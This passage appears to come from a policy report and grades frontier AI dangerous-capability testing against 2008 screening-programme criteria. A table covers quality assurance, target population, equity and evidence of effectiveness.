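Missing evidence can leave one criterion undecided but mean that another is not met. It is not yet possible to assess whether the benefits of testing outweigh its harms, because nobody has measured the benefits. But the 2008 list separately requires scientific evidence that a programme is effective, and a programme without that evidence fails the requirement even if it later turns out to work.

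| Criterion | Verdict | Reason | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing process (principle 10) | Met during development; not yet assessable after release | Leading developers test repeatedly before release, but it is unclear how often they repeat capability tests on models already on sale | A public schedule of repeat tests, with results |
| Recognised need | Met | The dangers are grave, and hacking has already caused harm | Strong evidence that models add little to the danger |
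| Defined objectives | Met for developers with published policies | Their policies name the dangers and link test results to decisions | Policies that no longer say what the tests are for |
| Defined target population | Met for released models from the largest developers; failed for internal models | Legal definitions exist, but OpenAI's framework covers internal models only in some cases | A definition that covers every frontier model from the start of training |
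| Integrated programme | Not yet assessable | OpenAI's reviews between stages are new, and the evidence comes mainly from the company | Outside confirmation that a bad result stops work |
| Quality assurance | Failed | Outsiders had not confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs, and testers rarely publish how often they miss known dangers | Regular blind checks with planted dangers |
| Equity | Not yet assessable | Nobody publishes a list of comparable models and the tests each received | Such a list, including open-weight models |
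| Evaluation planned from the outset | Failed | Companies review their policies, but none seems to have planned in advance how to measure whether testing reduces harm | A published plan, with measures chosen before the results are known |
| Evidence of effectiveness | Failed | Tests have changed decisions, but nobody has shown that this reduced harm | Randomised comparisons of safeguards, and audits of missed cases |
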